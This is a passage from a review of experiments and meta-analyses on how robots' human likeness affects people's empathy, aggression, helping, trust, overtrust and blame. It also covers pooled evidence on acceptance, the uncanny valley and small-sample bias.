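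Küster and colleagues showed each of 160 participants one video of either Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, Spot, the company's four-legged, doglike robot, or a Roomba. The videos of Atlas and Spot showed them either demonstrating their abilities or being abused, for example by being hit with a hockey stick. The researchers concluded that unexpectedly humanlike abilities might do more than looks to make a robot seem to have a mind, while looks might do more to elicit compassion and protection.

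A robot's sounds can also affect how people respond to it. Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* describes an experiment in which 40 people watched a robot that cried and choked when someone abused it and purred when someone was kind to it. The abuse left viewers physically agitated and upset. The experiment shows that people respond to a robot's apparent distress, but because every viewer saw the same robot, it did not test whether the response depends on the robot having a human shape.

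Films may also understate what people would feel in the room with a robot. Robohub's *Would you feel sorry for a simulated robot?* describes an experiment by Seo and colleagues in which people empathized more with a physical robot than with a simulated one. (Darling and colleagues mistakenly cite it as showing the opposite.) A filmed robot is real, but people still see it on a screen. However, films show everyone exactly the same event, so they may be worth using to compare robots even if people feel less.

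### Which features count most

Researchers can vary many more features in a written description than they could build into a robot. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) used a conjoint experiment, a method from market research in which people compare products that differ in several ways at once. The researchers showed 1,163 Americans 13 pairs of imaginary AIs and asked how wrong it would be to harm them. Each description covered seven features from a list of 11, such as body, language and purpose. The level of each feature was set at random so that the researchers could estimate its average effect on the answers.

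Every feature on the list affected people's judgments. The figures below are the average changes, in percentage points, in how often people judged an AI the more wrong to harm.

| Feature | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments to a great extent | Not at all | +24 |
| Expresses emotions to a great extent | Not at all | +22 |
| Recognizes emotions to a great extent | Not at all | +18 |
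| Cooperates with people to a great extent | Not at all | +18 |
| Humanlike body | No body | +16 |
| Robot-like body | No body | +7 |
| Works for a business | Social companionship | −10 |

Robots with a humanlike body therefore got about nine points more concern than those with a robot-like one, which supports Riek's finding with a far larger sample. But several kinds of behaviour had larger effects. If the effects add up, a plainly mechanical robot that acts on moral judgments would get more concern than a humanlike one that does not. Robots that worked for a business got less concern, which also fits Wang and Krumhuber's result.

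Ladak and colleagues wrote that an AI "expresses" emotions because some people think no machine can feel them. Participants had to imagine each AI from a written description. One person reading about a humanlike body might picture a friendly humanoid and another a lifelike android, so the experiment can't detect an uncanny valley. Describing a robot with good moral judgment is also much easier than building one that passers-by would recognize as having it.

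### A hundred dollars to kick a robot

People who think it is wrong to harm a robot may still do it. Lindsay Ouellette ran four experiments on aggression towards food delivery robots for her 2025 doctoral dissertation at Temple University in Philadelphia. She told Billy Penn, a local news site, in April 2026 that people were about as willing to harm a robot with human design features as one without. By then, delivery robots were on the city's streets and someone had kicked one over.

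Ouellette distinguished two motives. In what she calls moral violence, people hurt a robot they think deserves it, perhaps for blocking the path or breaking down. In instrumental violence, they want something else, such as money or attention. She had expected a malfunctioning robot to provoke more aggression, but money was the stronger motive. She told Temple Now, the university's news site, that people may say kicking a robot is wrong and not who they are, and then do it for $100. Telling people that robots were taking jobs made no difference.

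Human features may change how wrong people think it is to harm a robot without adding enough reluctance to outweigh a cash offer, which would reconcile Ouellette's result with Ladak's. The robots also differed. Yang's upright robots had legs and fell over when someone pushed them, whereas a delivery robot with eyes is still a box on wheels. Ouellette's finding is a good reason to doubt that eyes will protect a delivery robot, but it is much weaker evidence about humanoids.

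At a psychology conference in May 2025, Ouellette had reported more aggression towards delivery robots when she presented them as less human (*From Fiction to Friction*, 2025). This earlier result and the later one could both be right if taking away a robot's human qualities makes people less restrained but adding more doesn't make them gentler. Or the earlier effect may not have held up in later experiments. Without a confidence interval, "about the same" is a weak basis for ruling out a small benefit, and the public summaries of her work don't give one.

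Ouellette also found that people who were willing to harm the robots tended to deny them human qualities. According to Billy Penn's article, this means that giving robots human features creates the conditions for dehumanizing them. That conclusion goes further than the finding, because people may decide to kick a robot first and then excuse it by denying that the robot has feelings.

### Helping a delivery robot

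Ouellette counts failing to help a stuck robot as a form of abuse. In *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?*, Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) asked how much help people think they owe delivery robots. They showed 210 Americans videos of a simulated city in 2050, where pedestrians and delivery robots share the streets. In the videos, one character did another a small favour, such as warning of an approaching car, pointing out a closed road or picking up misplaced litter. Participants saw either people helping people, people helping robots, or robots helping people.

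Participants then rated how much they should help in similar situations, from −10 (prohibited) through 0 (allowed) and 5 (encouraged) to 10 (required). Those who had watched robots help people gave an average of 4.31 for helping a robot, nearly as high as their 4.51 for helping a person. Those who had watched people help robots gave 2.23 for helping a robot, and those who had seen no robots gave 1.58. Evidence that robots return favours therefore raised the ratings for helping robots more than an example of human kindness to them did.

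Chi and colleagues did not vary the robots' looks, so their results don't show whether a face would have made a difference. They also measured what people think they should do, not what they actually do, and passing on news of a road closure takes almost no effort. People more familiar with delivery robots tended to see them as more socially intelligent, and for that reason felt less obliged to help. This may worry delivery companies, because if that pattern holds on real streets, robots could get less help as they become more common and more of them need it.

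Yale's Interactive Machines Group tested whether people would intervene when someone mistreated a robot. According to Yale Daily News, an actor mistreated a robot in front of each participant while other robots looked on. Some participants told the actor to stop, and a few intervened before the abuse began. The same people might not confront a stranger kicking a delivery robot at night, because participants in a laboratory can assume that the researchers won't let anyone get hurt. But the comparison between participants is still informative, since they were more likely to help when the other robots expressed sadness. Whether people help a robot can therefore depend on how the robots around it behave, as well as on its own face or body.

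## Experiments on trust, acceptance and blame

Helping a stuck robot out of misplaced sympathy wastes a few seconds, but relying on a robot that can't do the job well can do much more harm. Trust in a robot is therefore worth raising only until it matches the robot's reliability. Beyond that point, people rely on the robot more than they should, which is called overtrust.

In another invented example, a robot checks boxes of parts and hands them to a worker, who can check each box again in five seconds. A faulty box that slips through takes ten minutes to repair. If the robot misses a fault in 2 boxes out of every 100, skipping the second check adds an average of 0.02 × 600 = 12 seconds of repairs per box, so the worker should check. If it misses a fault in only 1 box out of 200, skipping adds an average of 3 seconds, so she should not check. A worker who believes the first robot is as reliable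 as the second will lose an average of 7 seconds per box by skipping the check, and one who makes the opposite mistake will lose an average of 2 seconds by checking.

When researchers change a robot's looks but not its performance, any resulting difference in trust is unrelated to the robot's reliability. An experiment can therefore show that adding eyes to a robot raises trust without showing that the eyes are a good idea. If eyes made every worker more trusting, they would help workers who trust their robots too little but harm those who already trust theirs too much.

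### Eyes and a name on a factory arm

Rethink Robotics built Sawyer, a one-armed industrial robot, to work beside people without a fence, and gave it a screen that can show moving eyes. *The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust* (Roesler and Onnasch, 2020) tested whether the eyes help. The 44 participants in Berlin, mostly students, took boxes of Lego bricks from a Sawyer and built model circuit boards. Some participants saw eyes on the screen and read that the robot was a colleague named Tom. The others saw the maker's logo and read a technical description of the robot as a tool. The arm moved the same way for everyone and shone a light into each box as if to check the contents.

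The first eight boxes were correct. Two of the next eight contained a brick of the wrong colour. For some participants the wrong brick was pink instead of dark grey, which a machine that checks colours should never miss. For others it was light grey, a mistake that a person might make too.

People rated Tom less reliable than the tool, at 74 against 83 out of 100. The difference is large (d of about 0.8), though with so few people the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.4. Trust ratings were also lower for Tom, at 72 against 80, but chance alone would produce a gap like that about 6 times in 100. The kind of mistake had no clear effect on either rating.

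It isn't clear why the eyes and the name did harm. They didn't reliably make the arm seem more humanlike. It scored 1.92 with them and 1.74 without them on the five-point Godspeed scale. EU-OSHA's *Advanced robotics and automation*, a briefing from the European Union's workplace safety agency, suggests that a robot may seem less reliable when it can't meet the expectations that its humanlike features raise. Disappointment may have played a part in Berlin, but the averages include ratings that people gave before the arm had handed over any boxes. The eyes may also have done harm by making the arm look less like a tool.

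Participants' behavior did not match the trust they reported. Roesler and Onnasch timed how long participants took to build and check each board, assuming that people who trusted the robot would check less. The two groups took about the same time. Both also said they trusted the robot less after its mistakes, yet neither slowed down to check more carefully. But this measure is rather crude, because people get faster at building with practice, which could easily hide an extra second of checking.

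Roesler (2023), in *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, tested the effect of a name without the eyes. In the experiment, 51 people solved a puzzle with another industrial arm, moving disks between pegs as it directed. The arm was introduced in the instructions as either a colleague called Paul or a tool called PR-5. This time people trusted the humanlike and machinelike versions about equally and rated them about equally reliable. When the robot gave a wrong instruction, trust across both groups fell from 85 to 64, a far bigger change than any the eyes produced in the earlier experiment.

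People did rate Paul differently from PR-5 in one way, feeling that they better understood how he worked. They gave him 3.02 for transparency on a four-point scale, compared with 2.59 for PR-5. Yet both groups had the same robot making the same movements, and the life story contained nothing useful about how it worked. Roesler calls this a double-edged sword, because someone who wrongly thinks he understands a robot may not notice when it is about to go wrong. I would put less weight on the absence of harm, since the experiment was smaller than planned and could easily have missed a modest effect.

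Other comparisons also give little reason to make factory robots look humanlike. In *Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic Design on Trust in Industrial Robots*, 65 people worked with either a mechanical or a humanlike robot in a virtual assembly game. Trust rose in both groups during the game, and the final ratings did not differ reliably. Biermann, Brauner and Ziefle (2020), in *How context and design shape human-robot trust and attributions*, described robots to 228 people, who trusted technical-looking production robots more than humanlike ones.

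### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known evidence of overtrust comes from a robot with no face. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), the robot was a wheeled machine with two simple arms for pointing and a sign identifying it as an emergency guide. It led each of 26 participants to a meeting room, and half of them saw it take a wrong turn on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, and all 26 participants followed its directions, although they could have left the way they had come in, through a door with an exit sign.

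Only 13 of them had seen the robot perform badly, so the true share of such people who would follow it could be as low as about 75%, which would still be worrying in a fire. The team then tested other kinds of failure with a few more people. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, only a mistake during the emergency itself deterred people from following the robot. Even then, some headed for a dark room blocked by furniture.

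These people may not have been overtrusting the robot. The researchers considered that they may have guessed the fire was fake, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to finish the experiment. Following the robot to the back exit also made some sense, because an emergency robot might know where the fire is, but following its directions to the dark room is harder to justify.

The experiment had no humanlike robot for comparison, and everyone followed the plain one, so a face could not have increased the number who followed. It shows that people can overtrust a machinelike robot, perhaps because its job was written on its side, but it does not show that looks are irrelevant. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites earlier findings that politeness, speech and humanlike facial features tend to increase trust. If these features also increase trust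 during a fire, adding them to a guide robot could make overtrust worse.

People have also gone along with a faulty robot in calmer settings. Roesler and Onnasch describe a 2015 experiment by Salem and colleagues in which participants rated a robot less reliable and less trustworthy after it made errors, but were no less willing to do what it asked, which included pouring orange juice into a plant. Roesler and Onnasch suspect that people complied because the situation was so artificial. This is plausible, since participants had little to lose by ruining a laboratory's plant.

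A robot's manner may also make people more forgiving of its mistakes. *Cognitive Trust in HRI: "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if ..."* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines people's belief that a robot can do a task accurately. Attentiveness is pleasant in a robot, but it isn't evidence that the robot's answers are right.

### Round eyes and a small gamble

Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, used a physical robot called Furhat, a humanlike head with a face projected onto a mask from inside. This let them change its features in seconds. They based their hypothesis on research showing that adults with babyish faces seem more trustworthy. Each of 32 participants sat opposite the head and saw eight faces, with eyes that were large or small and round or narrow, and eyebrows that were thick or thin.

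For each face, participants rated the robot's trustworthiness and played a round of an economic game in which a player hands over some tokens, the tokens multiply, and the partner decides how many to give back. A player who trusts the partner hands over more. Participants knew nothing about how the robot would behave and never learned what it did with their tokens, so they could judge it only by its face.

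People rated faces with round eyes as more trustworthy than faces with narrow eyes (4.31 versus 3.75 out of 7, averaged across the other features), and they risked more tokens on the round-eyed faces. Large eyes did not increase trust, perhaps because they looked wrong on the mask. Some participants called them "alien in appearance". Thin eyebrows may have increased trust slightly, but the difference could have been due to chance.

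The stakes were low, since the reward was a chance to win one of two £25 vouchers. All eight faces were also humanlike, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would place less trust in a robot with no face. But it does show how easily a maker could gain some initial trust. People relied on the shape of a projected eye when deciding whether to risk their money, even though it has no bearing on whether a robot will return it.

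### What people expect a robot to know

A robot's appearance can also mislead people about what it can notice and work out. In Kopecka and Such's experiment on three household robots, the share of expected explanations that referred to a mind rose from 64% for the wheeled HSR to 72% for the humanoid Nao and 74% for the android Nadine. Most of this modest increase was between the HSR and Nao.

Participants were more likely to explain the HSR's actions in terms of sensors and scanning. They were also less likely to expect a humanlike robot to say that the user had asked it to do something. Kopecka and Such suggest that people may be reluctant to give orders to something that looks like a person, or may find it too eerie to talk to. A simpler possibility is that people expect a humanlike robot to see for itself what needs doing. If so, an owner might forget to tell an android about a hazard,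 such as an iron left on.

That is a guess about behaviour, because nobody in the experiment relied on a robot for anything. Participants also did not treat human likeness as a sign of competence. When they chose three words to describe their robot, words such as "intelligent" and "useful" were no more common for the android than for the HSR. Words such as "eerie" were chosen 14 times for the android and three times for each of the other robots.

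### Faces for bathing and for financial advice

Knight describes an experiment in which people wanted plain equipment to help them bathe but a more humanlike face for financial advice. It closely matches *Why Some Humanoid Faces Are Perceived More Positively Than Others* (2015), a study by Akanksha Prakash and Wendy Rogers at Georgia Tech. In that study, 32 younger and 32 older adults imagined a robot helping them at home with four kinds of task. They rated faces with different degrees of human likeness and explained their preferences in interviews.

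The original findings on bathing are more mixed than in Knight's summary. In both age groups, people disagreed more about bathing than about any other task. Many did not want a robot that looked human, because bathing is private. Others chose a human face because it reminded them of a nurse and of someone they could trust. A care home that bought one kind of bathing robot for everybody would probably upset some residents.

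Knight reports that when choosing a robot for financial advice, younger people tended to pick a face that mixed human and robotic features, while older people generally picked the most humanlike face. People who chose the mixed face thought it looked more intelligent than the "cute" robotic one. Fewer people may have chosen the robotic face because it looked childish. If so, a serious-looking machine with no face might have been more popular, but all the options Knight describes had faces, so they don't test this.

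*Robots with Display Screens* (2013) reports an experiment in which 30 people met a healthcare robot whose screen showed a humanlike face, a less humanlike silver face or no face. Eighteen people preferred the humanlike face, nine preferred no face and three preferred the silver face. People also found the silver face more eerie, so it would have been a poor compromise for a designer to choose.

### Blame in a coal mine

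Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016), in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, asked whether a robot's appearance affects how much people blame it when someone dies. They adapted a well-known moral dilemma in which a runaway train in a coal mine is about to kill four miners. A repair worker can switch it to a side rail, where it will kill one miner instead. Depending on the version, the worker is a man, a robot or an artificial intelligence at a fixed console, and either switches the train or leaves it alone.

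Earlier work by the same group found that people blame a man more for switching the train, but blame a robot more for doing nothing. The 2016 experiments added drawings. Two groups read the same description of an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", but one saw a mechanical robot and the other a humanoid.

In the first experiment, with 633 people online, the pattern held for the mechanical robot when the story used neutral wording. People gave it 31 points of blame for doing nothing and 24 for switching the train, while they gave the man 28 and 48. They judged the humanoid more like the man, blaming it about 10 points more for acting than for standing by. Malle and colleagues concluded that people find it more acceptable for a robot to sacrifice one person for four, but only if the robot looks mechanical.

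The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The mechanical robot differed reliably from the man and the humanoid did not, but this doesn't establish that the two robots differed from each other. In a direct comparison, the gap between them was one that chance alone would match or exceed about 11 times in 100. The second experiment, the largest with 941 people, did not reproduce the pattern, as people blamed every kind of worker more for acting than for not acting. The third, with 423 people and a slightly different story, again pointed towards the original result, but the difference between the mechanical robot and the man fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

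The results for the console also fit the theory poorly, because it looked nothing like a person, yet people blamed it in a pattern similar to the one for the man. Malle and colleagues suggest that people have no clear picture of an artificial intelligence and fall back on general ideas of right and wrong, but they had no data to test this. In the first experiment, about a third of participants thought it made no sense to blame a machine at all, whatever it looked like.

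The same people rated how much they would trust the worker and how comfortable they would be relying on it in a dangerous task. In the first experiment, they rated the mechanical robot and the humanoid equally. If the difference in blame is real, people could judge a humanoid more harshly for a decision even though they trusted it no more beforehand.

### What people said and what they did

Most of these experiments measured opinions. The table separates them from the few that recorded people relying on a robot or taking a risk on one.

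| Experiment | Stated trust or judgement | Reliance in action |
|---|---|---|
| Roesler and Onnasch, factory arm | Lower perceived reliability with eyes and a name | No reliable difference in time spent building and checking |
| Roesler, puzzle | Same trust with a human name, but the robot seemed easier to understand | No comparison |
| Robinette and colleagues, evacuation | Not the main test | Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot |
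| Barrow and Moore, projected faces | Higher trust with round eyes | More tokens risked with round eyes |
| Prakash and Rogers, household tasks | Preferred face depended on the task | None |
| Malle and colleagues, coal mine | Blame may depend on looks; trust did not | None |

Only two of the experiments in the table tested how a robot's looks affected both people's ratings and their behaviour. The two measures agreed for the projected faces, which people knew nothing else about, but not for the factory arm, which people had watched at work. These experiments are too few and too small to establish that looks matter less once people have seen what a robot can do. Experience also doesn't necessarily correct trust, since people followed a guide robot that had just got lost. Because ratings may not match behaviour, a company whose customers say they trust its new robot more now that it has eyes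 still needs to find out whether they have stopped checking the robot's work.

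## What the pooled studies show

One experiment with 30 or 40 people rarely settles a question, and the experiments on trust had mixed results. A meta-analysis combines many experiments. Researchers convert the results to a common scale, often d, and average them, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Suppose one study of 40 people finds a d of 0.8 and another of 200 people finds 0.2. The plain average is 0.5, but weighting each study by its size gives (40 × 0.8 + 200 × 0.2) / 240 = 0.3. Most meta-analyses of robots also allow for true differences between studies, since eyes on a factory arm may not have the same effect as a voice on a toy dinosaur. But pooling can't correct a flaw that most of the studies share, such as testing mainly students.

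### More humanlike against less humanlike

*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction*, by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021), is the most direct test of the belief about machinelike robots. They pooled 78 studies, with about 6,000 participants in total, that tested the effect of making a robot more humanlike. The overall effect favoured the more humanlike robot (d = 0.50).

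As with the invented delivery robot that had a face, that figure is easier to understand as a probability. Suppose we pick one person at random from those who met the more humanlike robot and one from those who met the other. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, the first person's score minus the second's, measured in those standard deviations, has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the first person gives the higher score is therefore Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a d of 0.50, d/√2 is about 0.35, which gives a chance of about 64%. If human likeness made no difference, the chance would be 50%.

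| Outcome | d | Chance that the person with the more humanlike robot scores higher | Reliably above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 0.50 | 64% | Yes |
| Acceptance | 0.88 | 73% | Yes |
| Trust | 0.73 | 70% | Yes |
| Liking | 0.61 | 67% | Yes |
| Task performance | 0.26 | 57% | No |
| Perceived safety | 0.17 | 55% | No |
| Empathy | 0.15 | 54% | No |

So the common belief is right on average for liking, trust and acceptance, but even for acceptance, about one pair in four shows the opposite. The lower rows are less certain than they may look. A d of 0.26 for task performance would be a useful gain if it were real, but the studies neither establish it nor rule it out.

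Humanlike features helped consistently only in social settings, such as companionship or teaching. Results were mixed in service and industrial settings. This makes sense because being enjoyable to talk to is part of a companion robot's job but not a factory arm's. The Berlin experiment in which eyes and a name made an industrial arm seem less reliable fits this pattern. The overall figure of 0.50 is therefore a poor guide to how people would respond to a face on a factory arm or a delivery box.

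According to a press notice carried by idw, a German science news service, developers can already use the findings to apply humanlike design "more strategically and effectively than before". The results support this claim if it means choosing features based on the robot's job.

### Why the famous experiments look stronger

The empathy result is surprising because viewers in Riek's experiment empathized more with the more humanlike of four mistreated robots. One likely reason is that the pooled average also includes studies whose robots differed much less than hers did. Another is that her robots were being abused, and a humanlike body may matter more when someone is hurting the robot than when it is only answering questions.

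The extra anger that Yang and colleagues recorded over their two upright robots was also far above the pooled effect of 0.15 for empathy, although anger at an abuser is not quite empathy. A cautious reading is that human likeness may increase sympathy when someone mistreats a robot, but that nobody has shown a general effect.

Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch also looked separately at framing, in which researchers change how they introduce a robot without changing the robot itself. The effect was 0.05, which makes the bet 51 to 49. Darling's experiment with the mallet is consistent with this result. A story seemed to make people hesitate, but the one about the unnamed "object" worked at least as well as the one about Frank, so a humanlike introduction had no clear advantage there either.

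The best-known experiments tend to overstate an effect, even if everyone involved was careful. Experiments with striking results are more likely to be published, reported in the news and cited by later researchers than those that found nothing, and some striking results are partly due to chance, especially in small samples.

### How much trust does human likeness buy?

The table gives 70% for trust, but estimates of this effect vary. Xu and colleagues pooled 44 results from 4,147 people on whether more humanlike voices, faces, movements, language and bodies increase trust. The average correlation was between 0.14 and 0.17. This is equivalent to a d of about 0.3 (using d = 2r/√(1 − r²)), less than half the 0.73 in the 2021 meta-analysis, and would lower the table's 70% to about 59%.

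Appearance had one of the weakest effects, with a correlation of 0.10 to 0.12 and a confidence interval that included zero. Correlations were somewhat higher for language (0.22), movement (0.20 to 0.31) and facial cues such as gaze and smiles (0.17 to 0.28). A machinelike body may therefore matter less than how the robot moves and talks, but the ranking is shaky. Xu and colleagues also ranked the same cues by how strongly they make people feel that someone is present. Facial cues came first with a correlation of 0.69, but that figure comes from one study of 24 people, who saw a robotic arm with or without gaze.

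The two meta-analyses differ partly because they pooled different kinds of studies. Xu and colleagues included chatbots and on-screen characters, and the cues had larger effects on trust in studies where a robot was physically present. They also excluded industrial robots and five articles that measured behaviour, such as how people divided resources. Their result therefore reflects whether people say they trust a robot, not whether they rely on it.

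Other pooled evidence is closer to the lower estimate. Blut, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision*, found a correlation of 0.19 between how humanlike a service robot seemed and how much people trusted it. They estimated that the true correlation ranges from −0.40 to 0.78 across settings, so in some settings people may trust a robot less when it seems more humanlike. They also describe a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, based on 21 samples, in which human likeness had a weak and unreliable effect on trust. Human likeness probably raises stated trust a little on average, but 0.73 is too high to use for planning.

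### Liking, and the missing end of Mori's curve

The meta-analyses agree more about the direction of the relationship between human likeness and liking. In *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022) used average Godspeed scores to test whether robots rated as more humanlike were also liked more. Across 131 ratings of robots from 93 groups of participants, liking rose with human likeness and then levelled off about three-quarters of the way up the scale.

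Human likeness explained about 5% of the variation in liking between samples. Adding other study characteristics, such as country, the share of women and whether the robot communicated, raised this to 23%. The 5% is closer to the 2021 meta-analysis than it sounds, because a d of 0.61 between two groups of equal size corresponds to about 8.5% of the variation in individual scores. The 5% concerns differences between study averages and the 8.5% concerns differences between people within studies, but in both cases human likeness leaves most of the variation unexplained.

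People rated iCub, a childlike humanoid, and Pepper as more humanlike than the average robot, but Nao was the one they liked more than average. James, a robot bartender, scored low on both humanlikeness and liking. Few robots of any kind scored badly for liking, and the median score was 3.92 out of 5. Someone who treats a machinelike robot less warmly than a humanoid may therefore still find it quite pleasant.

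Mara and colleagues could not test the drop in liking that Mori predicted for near-human robots. Average human-likeness scores ranged from 1.20 to 4.14 out of 5, with almost none above 3.5, and a third of all ratings were of one robot, Nao. Liking levels off where the data become sparse, which could be the peak before Mori's predicted drop, the start of a plateau, or a chance result from the few robots in that range. They concluded that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes the uncanny valley.

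The pooled results contradicted one part of Mori's idea, that movement exaggerates the whole curve. Moving robots scored 0.35 points higher for human likeness than still ones but were no better liked, and the curve had much the same shape for both. However, only 19 of the results involved still robots, and the people who coded the studies often disagreed about whether a robot had moved. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is too low to put much weight on this finding.

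Diel and colleagues seemingly found the opposite, a large uncanny valley effect of about 1.0 across 72 studies. The results differ mainly because people looked at different things. Diel and colleagues included distorted faces, computer renderings and pictures that blend a robot with a person. Mara and colleagues excluded blended pictures, partly because the software can leave ghostly traces that would make anything look eerie. Together, the two meta-analyses suggest that researchers can reliably make a near-human image unpleasant, but they do not establish whether an android in the same room will have that effect, or how humanlike it must be.

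### Where service robots benefit

Blut and colleagues combined 108 samples, totaling 11,053 people, from studies of service robots. Customers who saw a robot as more humanlike tended to like it more (a correlation of 0.53) and to be more willing to use it (0.35). More than half of the people in the willingness-to-use analysis had rated chatbots or other agents without a body. For physical robots alone, the correlation between human likeness and willingness to use was 0.30.

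The link between human likeness and willingness to use the robot varied with the service:

| Kind of service | Correlation | Correlation for all other services | People studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling information, such as financial advice | 0.49 | 0.30 | 560 |
| Serving people directly, as in hotels and health care | 0.44 | 0.34 | 238 |
| Education, entertainment and news | 0.28 | 0.42 | 1,043 |
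| Handling possessions, such as cleaning and freight | 0.17 | 0.36 | 132 |

Delivery robots belong in the last row, where Blut and colleagues expected the weak link because customers hardly deal with the robot and care mostly about the result. The difference held up when they considered ten features of the studies together, although it depends on only four results. The apparent advantage for financial advice did not hold up in that analysis, and the one for hotels and health care could have been due to chance even before it. Blut and colleagues still advise managers to use humanlike robots for banking, which is more than their evidence supports.

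Their advice to give robots a female look, name and voice is even weaker. They base it on the correlation being stronger for those robots (0.52) than for others (0.31), but this means only that seeming humanlike matters more when the robot is female, not that customers prefer female robots. Blut and colleagues had predicted the stronger correlation because they expected people to accept female robots less readily, leaving more for human likeness to make up.

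All these figures also relate one perception to another. Someone who already likes a robot may be more inclined to call it humanlike. A manager can control a robot's features but not how people perceive it. In the same meta-analysis, expressing emotions was strongly linked to how humanlike a robot seemed (0.69), voice was moderately linked (0.33), and gaze had no reliable link.

Blut and colleagues also tested who is most likely to see robots as humanlike, which helps assess the theory that uncertainty and loneliness encourage people to do so. People who were anxious about computers saw robots as somewhat more humanlike (a correlation of 0.20), which fits the theory if anxiety makes them keener to understand the machine. But so did people who felt competent with the technology (0.23) and people with negative attitudes to robots (0.17). Wanting contact with human staff was not reliably linked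 to seeing robots as humanlike. This doesn't refute the theory, because wanting human staff is not the same as being lonely, but it gives no support to the idea that customers who miss human staff will compensate by seeing a robot as a person.

They tested whether the relation between human likeness and willingness to use a robot was curved, found a straight line, and told managers not to worry about an uncanny valley. This is reassuring about the robots that businesses were using, but it is weak evidence about lifelike androids. The sample was mostly chatbots and ordinary humanoids, so the analysis could easily have missed a drop that affects only the most humanlike designs.

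### Robots compared with human staff

A humanlike robot may do better than a machinelike one and still do worse than a person. *The Robot–Human Paradox* (de Oliveira Santini, Lim and colleagues, 2025) pooled 62 studies with 19,668 participants that compared service by robots, including chatbots, with service by people. Customers generally felt less positive about service from a robot and were less willing to buy or return. The disadvantage was smaller in shops and electronics than in hospitality and health care, and smaller for simple tasks than for complex ones. Humanoid robots did better than other robots.

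Robots did better than people in embarrassing situations, such as buying condoms or seeking treatment for erectile dysfunction. de Oliveira Santini and colleagues attribute this to customers' belief that a robot has no feelings and doesn't judge them. If they are right, a humanlike robot could be at a disadvantage here, because a face that seems to react might bring the embarrassment back. A pharmacy that wants customers to speak freely might do best with a plain machine, even though humanoids did better on average. The pooled figures are not a direct test of how human likeness affects customers in embarrassing situations.

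How much harm a mistake would do could also matter. Bad medical advice, for example, may hurt a customer far more than a bad film recommendation. Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026) examine this kind of risk in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, a meta-analysis covering both robots and digital agents.

### Pictures in place of robots

Many of these studies showed people a picture, a video or a simulation, which is far cheaper than buying an android. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, tested whether this distorts the results. They collected studies in which people met a physical robot or saw the same kind of robot on a screen or in virtual reality. They found no reliable difference between physical and virtual robots in how humanlike the robot seemed, how much it felt like company, or how engaged people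 were. The average correlation between the way people met the robot and how humanlike it seemed was −0.01 (confidence interval −0.18 to 0.15).

The meta-analysis concludes that pictures and simulations are a workable substitute for physical robots. This seems fair for judging how humanlike a robot looks. For engagement, the interval ran from −0.41 to 0.04, so a medium-sized difference is still possible. Results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the substitute may work for some tasks and fail for others.

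Pictures may be a poor substitute for real robots in studies of trust, because Xu and colleagues found larger effects with robots that were physically present. Esterwood and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and others, which found that a robot's physical presence changed people's observed behavior but not what they reported. A picture is therefore a reasonable test of whether a new face looks friendly, but it won't reliably show whether people will follow the robot down a corridor.

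### Small samples and missing studies

The studies pooled in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* had a median sample of 21 people. If a researcher divides 21 people between two robots, the confidence interval for the effect size d extends about 0.9 in each direction. Pooling helps because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but only if studies that found no effect are included.

Some results are missing from the pooled studies, and others were reported without a number. Xu and colleagues collected 44 trust results, nine of which were reported only as "not significant". They calculated the average twice, once counting those nine as zero and once leaving them out, so their estimate is a range. Researchers can't do the same for unpublished studies.

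The service-robot data also give reason for caution about the link between human likeness and trust. The plain average of the correlations was 0.35, but it fell to 0.17 when Blut and colleagues gave larger samples more weight. Small studies had evidently found stronger links than large ones, a common pattern when small studies without a striking result go unpublished. Blut and colleagues also calculated how many unseen studies with no effect would make each finding unreliable. The number was 23 for trust, below the usual rule-of-thumb minimum of 130, and 2,083 for willingness to use the robot, which is much safer. For willingness to use the robot, the unpublished studies they obtained also showed a stronger link (0.57) than the published ones (0.31), the reverse of what a bias towards positive results would produce.

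The problem is worst in research on children. Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, found 20 usable studies. They separated social trust, such as telling a robot a secret, from trust in its competence. Children showed slightly more social trust in more humanlike robots (d = 0.18), but the interval, −0.02 to 0.38, included zero. They estimated that a typical study had an 11% chance of detecting an effect that small. For an 80% chance, a researcher would need 491 children in each of two groups.

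When such studies do detect a small effect, they overstate it. With 34 children in each group, a difference must reach a d of about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.18, every study that detects it will report an effect more than two and a half times its true size.

Stower and colleagues also report tentative evidence that humanlike features lower children's trust in a robot's competence. The way they sorted the studies suggests a simpler cause than the disappointed expectations Knight warned about. They counted a robot that makes mistakes as more humanlike than one that doesn't, because earlier research had found that people see it that way. Three of the 12 results on competence compared a faulty robot with a reliable one, and it is reasonable for children to trust the faulty one less.

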